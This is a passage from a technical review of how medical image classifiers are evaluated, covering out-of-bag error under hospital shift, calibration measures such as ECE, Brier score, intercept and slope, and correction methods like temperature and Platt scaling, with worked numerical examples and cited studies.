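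The changes range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.024, and the internal figures don't help predict which to expect. The two stomach surgery forests, from the same study of 998 patients at 16 centres, differed by 0.012 internally and 0.151 externally. The external gap is uncertain because that group had only 398 patients across both operations. The liver transplant result is weaker evidence than it looks, because testing on later patients shows that a model is stable over time but provides little evidence about a change of hospital.

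As in the depression data, the bowel surgery forest lost all of its advantage over logistic regression at new centres. The forest had an internal AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for a logistic regression in the same study, but their external AUCs were 0.60 and 0.61.

The emergency admission forests lost 0.018 of AUC on average in the new regions, even though the test data differed from the training data in several ways. The admission rate was 10.4% in the test regions and 7.8% in the training regions. The patient's region was one of the predictors, and the three test regions did not appear in the training data. Some diagnoses, such as rheumatoid arthritis, were missing from the test data. But all the practices belonged to one national database with one coding system, and the training patients came from 300 of them. A forest trained at a single hospital and moved to one with different record-keeping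 has neither advantage. With the basic predictors, the forest's small lead over a conventional survival regression (0.752 to 0.740) vanished in the new regions, where both scored 0.736. With the additional predictors, it kept most of a larger lead.

An easy task also helps. In *An explainable machine learning approach for Alzheimer’s disease classification* (2024), a forest trained on one large American dataset separated healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease in another dataset with 98.3% accuracy. But training on many sites doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Bhalerao and colleagues also tested the ready-made random forest in MRIQC, a widely used program for checking the quality of brain scans. Its developers had trained it on 1,102 scans from 17 sites in autism research. On the 11 groups of scans from older adults, its balanced accuracy averaged only 67.5%.

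None of these results includes both an out-of-bag error and an external error for the same forest. Sarica and colleagues list out-of-bag accuracy for some studies and accuracy from cross-validation or a separate test set for the others. One forest in their table, by Lebedev and colleagues, correctly classified about 90.3% of a separate test set of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, but the table gives no out-of-bag figure for it. Doran and colleagues report out-of-bag errors for forests that predict survival, but all their patients came from one hospital. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it should carry over fairly well to out-of-bag error, because cross-validation with mixed sites and out-of-bag testing both test a forest on random patients from the same sites as its training data.

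Coleman, Kaufeld and colleagues (2019), in *Locally Optimized Random Forests*, come closer to a direct test, though outside medicine. They forecast how many people in each county would lose power in a hurricane. For each of six storms, they trained forests on the other 16 storms, chose the settings with the lowest out-of-bag error, and forecast the outages for the storm left out. Any two of these training sets had 15 storms in common, so the out-of-bag errors can hardly have differed much, yet the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 4 for Hurricane Matthew and about 15 for Hurricane Irma.

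### Weighting the out-of-bag error towards the target hospital

Developers can sometimes adjust the out-of-bag error to fit another hospital. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same at both hospitals, so it cancels when one joint distribution is divided by the other:

P_B(x, y) / P_A(x, y) = P_B(x) / P_A(x) = w(x)

The target error is then an average over hospital A's own patients, with each patient counted w(x) times: E_B[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_A[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]. With the out-of-bag votes ŷᵢ in place of the forest's answers, this gives

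weighted OOB error = Σᵢ w(xᵢ) ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 patients, 900 scanned on a new scanner and 100 on an old one. The out-of-bag votes misclassify 45 of the new-scanner patients (5%) and 25 of the old-scanner patients (25%), so the ordinary out-of-bag error is 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. Hospital B takes 30% of its scans on the new type of scanner and 70% on the old type. To estimate the same forest's error at B, we give each of A's new-scanner patients a weight of 0.30/0.90, or 1/3, and each old-scanner patient a weight of 0.70/0.10, or 7. The weighted error is (45/3 + 25 × 7) / (900/3 + 100 × 7), which is 19%. B can make this estimate without any diagnoses of its own by counting its scans from each type of scanner.

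The adjusted figure is less precise because it depends mostly on the 100 patients from the old scanner. If the mistakes were independent, its 90% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 24%, whereas the interval for the original 7% would extend little more than one percentage point either way.

A similar adjustment works for prevalence shift, with weights that depend on the diagnosis instead of the input. Suppose the out-of-bag votes have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. If 10% of A's patients have the disease, the out-of-bag error is 4.8%. At a hospital where 40% have it, and where patients with and without the disease look the same as their counterparts at A, the error would be 13.2%.

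Weighting fails when the relationship between the input and the diagnosis differs between hospitals. In the earlier example, the forest recognises only the X-ray machine, and all of B's X-rays are portable. The weighted out-of-bag error is therefore the error on A's portable X-rays, 20%, but the true error at B is 80%. The weights correct for the mix of machines, but a portable X-ray usually comes from a sick patient at A and from an ordinary patient at B. No weight based on the input alone can correct for that difference.

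The method also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs at B must also occur at A. Coleman and colleagues, who also use such weights to grow the trees, state this assumption. In practice, the overlap can be very small. Of the 156 patients in Doran and colleagues' study, only one was scanned on a Philips Intera machine. For a hospital that uses only that machine, the weighted out-of-bag error would be 0% or 100%, depending on whether that patient is classified correctly.

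When the weights are based on whole images instead of scanner types, developers have to estimate them. They can train a second classifier to tell A's images from B's and convert its probabilities into odds. If this classifier is almost always right, as Rafferty and Rajan's network was with public X-ray datasets, nearly all of A's images get weights close to zero, and the result depends on the remaining handful.

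For a scanner that is absent from hospital A's data, P_A(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined. The formula still gives an estimate, but it covers only scanners that A has used. Suppose 60% of hospital B's scans come from a machine that A also uses, with an error of 5%, and 40% come from a machine that A has never had. The weighted out-of-bag error is 5%, but the true error at B could be anywhere from 3% to 43%, because the error on the unfamiliar machine could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

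## What does calibration measure, and how is it corrected?

Calibration, unlike the out-of-bag error, concerns the probabilities a classifier gives to individual patients. Developers can often improve it after training with a simple correction, if the patients they use to fit the correction resemble those who come later.

### Confidence and disease risk

The definition depends on which probability is meant. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, and it is calibrated if

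P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p.

A disease risk is calibrated if

P(the patient has the disease | risk = p) = p for every p.

In a yes-or-no task, a patient with an estimated risk of 0.2 gets the answer "no disease" with a confidence of 0.8. Suppose a classifier estimates a risk of 0.8 for 100 patients, and 70 of them have the disease. It estimates a risk of 0.2 for another 100, and 10 of them have it. The classifier is right about 160 of the 200 patients, or 80%, which matches its confidence, even though both risk estimates are 10 percentage points too high.

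Calibration also differs from accuracy and AUC. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) points out that a model that always predicts the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 0.1 meets this standard, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. Its AUC is 0.5, and its accuracy is 90% only because it classifies every patient as disease-free.

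A good AUC doesn't guarantee good calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had compared on 2 million British patients. The AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. A treatment threshold of 20% risk would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 under QRISK2 and 206 under the Framingham model.

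Even a calibrated risk is an average across a group of patients, whose individual risks can differ. For example, 100 patients with a predicted risk of 0.25 could include 50 with a true risk of 0.10 and 50 with a true risk of 0.40. Van Calster and colleagues call it "utopic" to expect the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics.

A patient's estimated risk also depends on which patients happened to be in the development data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, want developers to quantify this uncertainty. In one of their examples, a model gives a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. In their simulations, models developed on small samples often gave the same person risks anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even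 a small uncertainty can matter. For example, one man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk was at least 5%. The model's equation gave him a risk of 5.1%, but his average risk across models refitted to resampled data was 4.7%.

### Expected calibration error

The most common summary for neural networks is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test cases into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weight the gaps by bin size:

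ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here is the calculation for 100 cases in three bins.

| Confidence | Cases | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **0.080** |

The ECE depends on how the cases are binned. Merging the two lower bins reduces it to 0.06 without changing any prediction, because overconfidence in one bin nearly cancels underconfidence in the other. The 50 merged cases have an average confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66. Very narrow bins raise the ECE. If the confidences differed slightly and each case had its own bin, a right answer at about 0.95 confidence would add a gap of 0.05 and a wrong one a gap of 0.95, and the ECE would be about 0.32.

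Small samples also raise the ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it in either direction. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences in the table would have an average ECE of about 0.05 on 100 cases, so much of the 0.08 could be due to chance. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which, on little data, a perfectly calibrated model could have a higher ECE than a mediocre one. Published values are also hard to compare, because researchers use different numbers of bins, such as 15 or 20, and either consider only the predicted class or average over all classes.

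### Brier score, intercept and slope

The Brier score needs no bins. With rᵢ for the predicted risk of patient i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if she has the disease and 0 if not,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), so lower is better. At a prevalence of 10%, a model that gives every patient a risk of 0.1 scores 0.09. A model that correctly gives a tenth of the patients a risk of 0.55 and the rest 0.05 scores 0.0675. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second separates patients better. Because the score mixes calibration with discrimination, it can't show on its own which of them is causing a poor result. It also varies with prevalence. When half the patients have the disease, giving everyone a risk of 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25.

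Medical statisticians often describe the direction of the error with two numbers, which they get by fitting a logistic regression to the predictions:

logit P(yᵢ = 1) = α + β × logit(rᵢ), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The calibration intercept α should be 0 and the calibration slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A negative intercept indicates that predicted risks are too high. To measure how far off they are on average, statisticians usually fix β at 1 and fit α alone. When they fit both, α gives the correction at a predicted risk of 0.5.

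The sign of the intercept is easy to misread. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports an intercept of −1.83 and a slope of 0.56 for a model of diabetes in pregnancy. With these values, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 14%, which is an overestimate. The paper interprets the intercept as underestimation, but its other results also point to overestimation. Only 14.7% of the women developed the condition, so if the predicted risks were simply too low, the ECE could not exceed 0.147, and the paper reports 0.341. The test set had only 160 women, 23 of them with the condition, so the slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 1.09.

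The slope alone is not enough to assess calibration, because a model that doubles everyone's true odds still has a slope of exactly 1. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, reviewed 40 papers and found that 30 treated the slope as a measure of calibration. Even with an ideal intercept and slope, predicted risks can be right on average but wrong in the middle of the range. A curve of observed frequency against predicted risk can reveal this error, but Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for such a curve.

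### Why neural networks became overconfident

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities in two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was not true of the larger networks that had replaced them. When classifying small photographs into 100 categories, a 5-layer network of a 1998 design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%.

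The usual training loss explains much of this. For each training image, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right. A large network can classify almost all its training images correctly, and further training then mostly raises its confidence. On new images, some of those confident answers are wrong. During one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by the average loss on the same images.

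Guo and colleagues found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalisation (a rescaling of the signals between layers), and in those with a weaker penalty on large weights, but they did not claim that these factors were the cause. Some later networks do not fit this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier designs. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covered eight tasks, four of them in medical imaging, and found that classifiers adapted from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

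### Correcting the probabilities

Common calibration methods change only the trained network's output. Developers fit them on labelled data from patients kept out of training. In a two-class task, the network's raw output is a logit z, which it converts into a probability with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Platt scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and chooses a and b to minimise the loss on the held-out patients. Since z is the logit of the predicted risk, this is the same regression that gives the calibration slope and intercept, so those two values can be used directly as a and b to correct the predictions.

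Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It fits the rising step function closest to the outcomes. Suppose four patients, from lowest score to highest, are healthy, diseased, healthy and diseased. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the fitted risks are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Isotonic regression can correct curves that Platt scaling can't, but it overfits when there are few patients. In this example, the fitted risks of 0 and 1 are each based on a single patient.

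Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single constant T. Without scaling, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1 and the probability falls to 0.73. With T = 0.75, the probability rises to 0.94. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

Guo and colleagues compared these correction methods on photographs and text. Matrix scaling, in the last column, extends Platt scaling to many classes by adjusting each class's logit using the logits of all the classes.

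| Task | ECE before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes (110-layer network) | 16.5% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (110-layer network) | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (152-layer network) | 5.5% | 4.8% | 1.9% | Fitting failed |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 6.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

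With 100 classes, matrix scaling fits 10,100 constants, compared with one for temperature scaling, and it made calibration worse. Many medical classifiers are closer to the case in the last row, where the choice of method hardly mattered.

Temperature scaling can't correct every error. A logit of 0 stays at 0 whatever the temperature T is, so a predicted risk of 0.5 doesn't change. When predicted risks are consistently too high, as in the diabetes model, developers need the constant b in Platt scaling or a more flexible curve.

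Nor does a single temperature help to find mistakes in a two-class task. Dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC stays the same, as do the answers at a threshold of 0.5. The least confident 5% of cases are also the same patients as before. (With three or more classes, the predicted classes stay the same, but the order of cases by confidence can change.)

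### Probabilities from a random forest

Random forest software estimates the probability of disease without using a logit. It usually takes either the share of trees that vote for the disease or the share of diseased training patients in the leaf that the new patient reaches, averaged across trees. The two estimates are the same when all the training patients in each leaf have the same diagnosis.

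A random forest's vote share, the fraction of its trees that vote for a diagnosis, need not equal the probability of that diagnosis. As *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) notes, a forest of 500 trees needs only 251 correct votes to give the right answer. Suppose 60% of patients with certain test results have a disease. If every tree picks the likelier diagnosis, all 500 vote for disease and the share is 1.0. With fully grown trees, the share is often closer to 0.6, because each tree returns the diagnosis of one or a few similar training patients, and about 60% of such patients had the disease.

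The size of the trees matters because small trees group patients whose risks differ, and large trees estimate risks from very few patients. In simulated data with two predictors, Shaker and Hüllermeier got better calibration when they limited trees to four questions deep than when they limited them to two or eight. More trees also made the probabilities less noisy. On 30 real datasets, none of the corrections they tested was consistently better than leaving the forest uncorrected, and a forest with well-chosen settings often matched or beat the best of them.

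Developers who still want to recalibrate a forest can do so without setting aside patients for calibration. They pair each training patient's out-of-bag vote share with that patient's diagnosis, fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the pairs, and apply the fitted correction to the full forest's votes on new patients. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite a comparison in which out-of-bag votes generally did better than a separate calibration set, and *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) cites a recommendation to use them for small datasets. Any leak that distorts the out-of-bag error also distorts this correction.

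### When experts disagree about the label

All these measures compare a probability with a label, and in medical imaging the label is often a majority vote among experts. Suppose 70% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of mark a melanoma and 30% would call it a harmless mole. If enough of them vote, the majority label for such a mark will almost always be melanoma. A classifier calibrated to these labels should then give melanoma a probability of almost 100%, even though 30% of experts would disagree.

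Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with three groups of cases, one with a 70/30 split. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels gave T = 0.62, which raised the confidence. The ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against those labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against the label of a randomly chosen annotator. The standard test therefore showed an improvement even though the confidence had moved further from expert opinion.

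They also tested classifiers on about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses. For one network, the ECE against a random annotator was 25.9% before correction and 18.7% after ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting the temperature to the spread of annotators' opinions reduced it to 9.8%. However, the annotators were simulated, with an average agreement of 75%. Their disagreement depended only on the agreed diagnosis, not on how difficult each photograph was, so the percentages may not apply to real dermatologists.

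Another of their datasets consisted of everyday photographs, each with about 51 labels from real people. Calibrating with the majority labels gave an ECE of 4.3%, while calibrating with all the labels gave 1.5%. Using one randomly chosen person's label for each image worked as well as using all of them. A hospital may therefore not need more readings to calibrate a classifier this way, but it does need to keep the individual readings instead of only the majority vote.

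This kind of calibration makes the classifier's confidence match the chance that an expert would agree with it, which can differ from the chance that the patient has the disease. Where a biopsy or a CT scan can settle the diagnosis, calibrating to that result is more useful.

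## Does calibration hold when the hospital, scanner or population changes?

Calibration usually gets worse at another hospital, and a correction fitted to the source hospital's patients often does little to restore it. If only the prevalence of the disease has changed, the new hospital can correct the probabilities exactly without new diagnoses, but it needs them if the definition of the disease has changed.

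### When the share of diseased patients changes

The correction for prevalence multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. It works because Bayes' rule splits the odds of disease for a patient with input x into two parts. With π for the prevalence,

P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first part is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such an X-ray is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Prevalence shift does not alter how each class looks, so the likelihood ratio is the same at both hospitals, and dividing B's odds by A's leaves

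odds at B = odds at A × [π_B / (1 − π_B)] / [π_A / (1 − π_A)]

Suppose a classifier is calibrated at hospital A, where 20% of patients have the disease, and predicts an 80% risk for a patient. Her odds are 4 to 1. If the prevalence at hospital B is 5%, her odds there would be 4 × (5/95) / (20/80), or 0.84, which is a risk of 46%. By the same formula, a predicted risk of 20% should be 5% at B, 50% should be 17%, and 95% should be 80%. Without the correction, every patient's predicted risk is too high, although the AUC is unchanged.

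The correction subtracts 1.56 from every patient's logit. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves a risk of 50% at 50%, and the correct figure here is 17%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* tested temperature scaling on 30 medical image tasks, with target test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as common as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not prevent it. The researchers then fitted a temperature and a constant for each class to source data, weighting each patient by P_B(y)/P_A(y). This kept the calibration error close to zero, even when they supplied slightly wrong prevalences. In the two-class tasks, it also reduced the share of wrong answers by a quarter on average. But they made the target sets by drawing different proportions of each class from the same data, so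 each class was certain to look the same in source and target. Between two real hospitals, the appearance of a class may differ too.

Hospital B also needs to know its prevalence. It can use its own records or, if it has none, work backwards from the share of patients the classifier flags, which is

share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and it flags 14% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 5%. If B's scanner has lowered the specificity to 85% without anyone noticing, the classifier flags about 19% of patients, and the same calculation gives 11%. The correction would then lower the 80% risk to 66% instead of 46%.

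Prevalence can also shift within groups of patients while the overall figure stays the same. Suppose half of A's X-rays show a chest drain, and 75% of the X-rays with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of the X-rays without a drain. At B, 50% of the X-rays in each group show a pneumothorax. The overall prevalence is 50% at both hospitals, so the formula leaves the classifier's risks unchanged. Yet a classifier that has learned to use the drain gives risks at B that are too high for patients with drains and too low for the others. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found this pattern in a pneumothorax classifier when they tested it on data with equal numbers in each group.

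They also trained a network on X-rays in which drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together. When they tested it on pneumothorax patients without drains and healthy patients with drains, its AUC was 0.23, much worse than guessing. Recalibrating patients with and without drains separately, to a common prevalence, raised the AUC to 0.73. This worked because it moved one group's scores relative to the other's, which a single correction for everyone could not have done. But it also lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73 on the easier comparison, between pneumothorax patients with drains and healthy patients without them. The test sets had only 100 images. A hospital that uses this method must also know which patients have a drain.

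### When the mix of patients changes

Under covariate shift, the chance of disease given the input is the same at both hospitals, so one might expect a calibrated classifier to stay calibrated. It does if its risk is right for every kind of patient. But calibration only requires the risk to be right on average among patients with the same score, and that average depends on who they are:

P_B(y = 1 | risk = r) = average of P(y = 1 | x) over B's patients with risk r

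In the earlier example, half of the patients with a predicted risk of 25% had a true risk of 10%, and the other half had a true risk of 40%. Suppose the lower-risk patients are young, the higher-risk patients are old, and the model ignores age. If hospital B's patients with this score are 80% old and 20% young, 34% of the whole group have the disease. The model underestimates the group's average risk, even though the true risk at each age is the same as before.

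Developers can correct this kind of error if they know which characteristics matter and hospital A has enough patients of each kind. They weight A's patients to match B's mix, as with the out-of-bag error, and then refit the calibration.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) links these two kinds of shift to the purpose of the model. A prognostic model often predicts an outcome from its causes, such as death from age and blood pressure. A new mix of patients then changes the causes, which alters the AUC but not the calibration. A diagnostic model usually predicts a disease from its effects, such as a shadow on an X-ray. A new mix then changes the prevalence, which breaks calibration but leaves the AUC the same. This helps in choosing which measure to check first, but the age example shows that a prognostic model can be relied on to stay calibrated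 only if it gets the risk right for every kind of patient.

### When the definition of disease changes

Suppose hospital B's X-rays look exactly like A's, and the classifier gives 100 of them a 30% risk of pneumothorax. If B's radiologists define pneumothorax as A's do, they will label 30 of the 100 as positive. If they also count thin rims of air that A's radiologists ignored, they might label 45. The images are identical in both cases, so any correction computed from B's unlabelled images, however many there are, gives the same risk in both and must be wrong in at least one.

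Concept shift can therefore be mistaken for ordinary miscalibration. If a model's predicted risks are too high at a second hospital, the cause may be a fault in the model or just a stricter definition of the disease there.

### When the machine changes

A new scanner can change patients' scores even if the patients and their diagnoses stay the same. Suppose a classifier gives 800 of 1,000 patients a 5% risk of pneumothorax, and 40 of those 800 have one. A blurrier machine hides the edge of the lung in 60 other patients with a pneumothorax, so their estimated risk drops to 5% too. Now 100 of the 860 patients in this group have a pneumothorax, or about 12%. Image noise that resembles a lung edge would instead make the estimates too high, so developers can't know in advance which error a new scanner will cause.

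*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested how well a temperature fitted at the source works on images from other scanners. It used blood-cell classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.4% at the source and 34.8% on images from other scanners. Applying the source's temperature reduced the error on those images only to 31.5%, because the classifiers were already well calibrated at the source and the fitted temperature was therefore close to 1. A temperature fitted to all the target labels reduced the ECE to 7.0%, which is still far above its level at the source. Fitting the temperature to only 32 labelled target images gave an ECE within two percentage points of that 7.0%.

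### Calibration on corrupted photographs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how methods for estimating uncertainty behave when the test data differ from the training data. The researchers trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs corrupted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, each at five strengths. The true labels stayed the same, so the experiment resembles a change of scanner more than a change of patients.

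Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption got stronger. The table gives the ECE in the middle of the range of corruptions and at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corrupted test sets exceeded. Dropout here means averaging many predictions from one network, randomly switching off parts of it for each prediction. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

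| Method | 10 classes, median | 10 classes, upper quartile | 1,000 classes, median | 1,000 classes, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On photographs, temperature scaling gave better calibration than no correction in every column of this study's results, although people often cite the study as proof that the method fails under shift. Its ECE did rise steeply on the harder corruptions. Ensembles were best calibrated there, probably because the predictions of separately trained networks differ more on unfamiliar images, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the width of a single network brought no such gain, so the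 ensemble's advantage doesn't come from size alone.

The ranking was different on other data. When Ovadia and colleagues scrambled the categories in a dataset of ad clicks, temperature scaling had a higher median ECE (11.3%) than no correction (9.7%). The ensemble, at 10.0%, was no better than the uncorrected network, and dropout was best at 8.5%. This matters for hospitals because patient records look more like a table of categories than a photograph.

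### Real changes of hospital and scanner

Artificial corruptions leave out much of what differs between hospitals. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks for their eight tasks and tested them on shifts that arise in practice. The table shows the four medical tasks.

| Medical task | Source images | Target images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density on mammograms, 4 classes | One type of scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the source scanner |
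| Chest X-rays, normal or diseased | Stanford | A Boston hospital |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease, 5 classes | A large US dataset | Two smaller datasets from other countries |
| Tissue slides, 2 classes | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |

The other four involved photographs or drawings, with changes such as wildlife cameras in new locations or different subtypes of the same object. Roschewitz and colleagues compared five ways of training the networks and ten ways of correcting their probabilities afterwards, and measured ECE and the Brier score.

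Two of the training methods discourage extreme probabilities. Label smoothing replaces the training labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values (0.975 and 0.025 for two classes). Entropy regularisation adds a penalty for concentrating the probability on one class. Without correction after training, networks trained with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two sets of everyday photographs, their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained networks. Neither method was as consistent alone. Once the researchers applied a correction after training, the choice of training method made no consistent difference.

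The most effective correction for a single network used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues took the source patients reserved for calibration and added about a tenth as many photographs of textures. They labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, then fitted the temperature to the combined set. This improved calibration under shift across the tasks, including the medical ones. More elaborate corrections designed for shifted data did no better than simple ones that used the same extra images.

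Photographs of textures probably help with mammograms because they raise the temperature. A network that is confident about a texture has a large loss on it, and fitting the temperature can reduce that loss only by lowering confidence on all images. Suppose the temperature rises from 1 to 1.5, which lowers a confidence of 95% to 88%. If the network is right about 95% of such cases at hospital A and 85% at hospital B, the calibration error at B shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3, but the error at A grows from 0 to 7.

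In practice, Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods that improved calibration under shift made it worse at the source, sometimes substantially, on several tasks, including the chest X-rays, eye disease and tissue slides. A developer who judges a correction only by its ECE at the source would reject the methods that did best elsewhere. If the explanation above is right, the textures would also worsen calibration at a hospital where the network is not confident enough. The benefit may be slightly overstated too, because the researchers chose one tenth after comparing results that included the shifted test sets.

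Networks adapted from foundation models remained better calibrated under shift, whichever correction was used. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the same design with and without the earlier training and attributed the gain to that training rather than to size, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. But in the blood cell study, a classifier built on a foundation model still had an ECE above 30% on a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues retrained the foundation models for each task, while the blood cell classifiers used theirs unchanged.

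Ensembles improved calibration further, even with only three networks. Correcting each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift than correcting the average, but worse calibration at the source. Averaging tends to lower confidence, and a correction fitted afterwards to source patients may raise it again. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowered their confidence too far. Ensembles of adapted foundation models, with each network corrected before averaging, gave the best overall results.

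These comparisons can help a developer choose a method, but they don't establish an upper limit on how wrong the probabilities might be at a given hospital. In the chest X-ray and eye disease tasks, the scanner, population and prevalence changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

### Does source calibration make errors more confident?

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, studied the same move from Stanford to Boston X-rays and reached a more alarming conclusion. They trained two common networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They fitted a temperature on Stanford images for each combination of network and finding, then applied it to between 1,702 and 1,816 Boston images. The last two columns show the Boston results before and after scaling.

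| Network and finding | AUC, Stanford | AUC, Boston | Temperature | ECE | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.805 | 2.2% → 2.8% | 83.3% → 86.4% |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.746 | 18.1% → 18.1% | 72.1% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 4.9% → 4.6% | 79.1% → 81.9% |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.764 | 10.0% → 10.5% | 70.2% → 74.1% |

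The AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.13. Scaling hardly changed the ECE, but average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration at the source can make a classifier less safe elsewhere, and that an evaluation based only on ECE may hide this.

However, the rise in confidence on errors follows from the arithmetic of temperature scaling, so it is not evidence about the new hospital. If z is a patient's logit and T is the temperature, the confidence in the predicted class is σ(|z| / T). All four temperatures are below 1, so scaling raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong, except one at exactly 50%. It would have done the same to the errors at Stanford. Temperatures above 1 would have lowered the confidence on errors in all four cases.

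The size of the rise is also close to what the formula predicts. At a temperature of 0.805, a single answer with 83.3% confidence would rise to 88.0%, and the average confidence of the ResNet's pneumothorax errors rose from 83.3% to 86.4%. The average rose a little less because the errors differ in confidence, and those already near 100% can rise very little.

Higher confidence on errors can still have consequences. Suppose a hospital lets the software clear an X-ray without a radiologist whenever its confidence is at least 90%. A temperature of 0.805 would raise the confidence of a wrong answer from 87% to 91%, and the X-ray would be cleared without review. The hospital could avoid this by rescaling its threshold in the same way, because temperature scaling in a two-class task doesn't change how cases rank by confidence.

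The source temperature corrected for the networks' apparent underconfidence at Stanford but brought no clear benefit at Boston, which is stronger evidence against using it. The Brier score at Boston did not improve in any of the four cases and got slightly worse in three.

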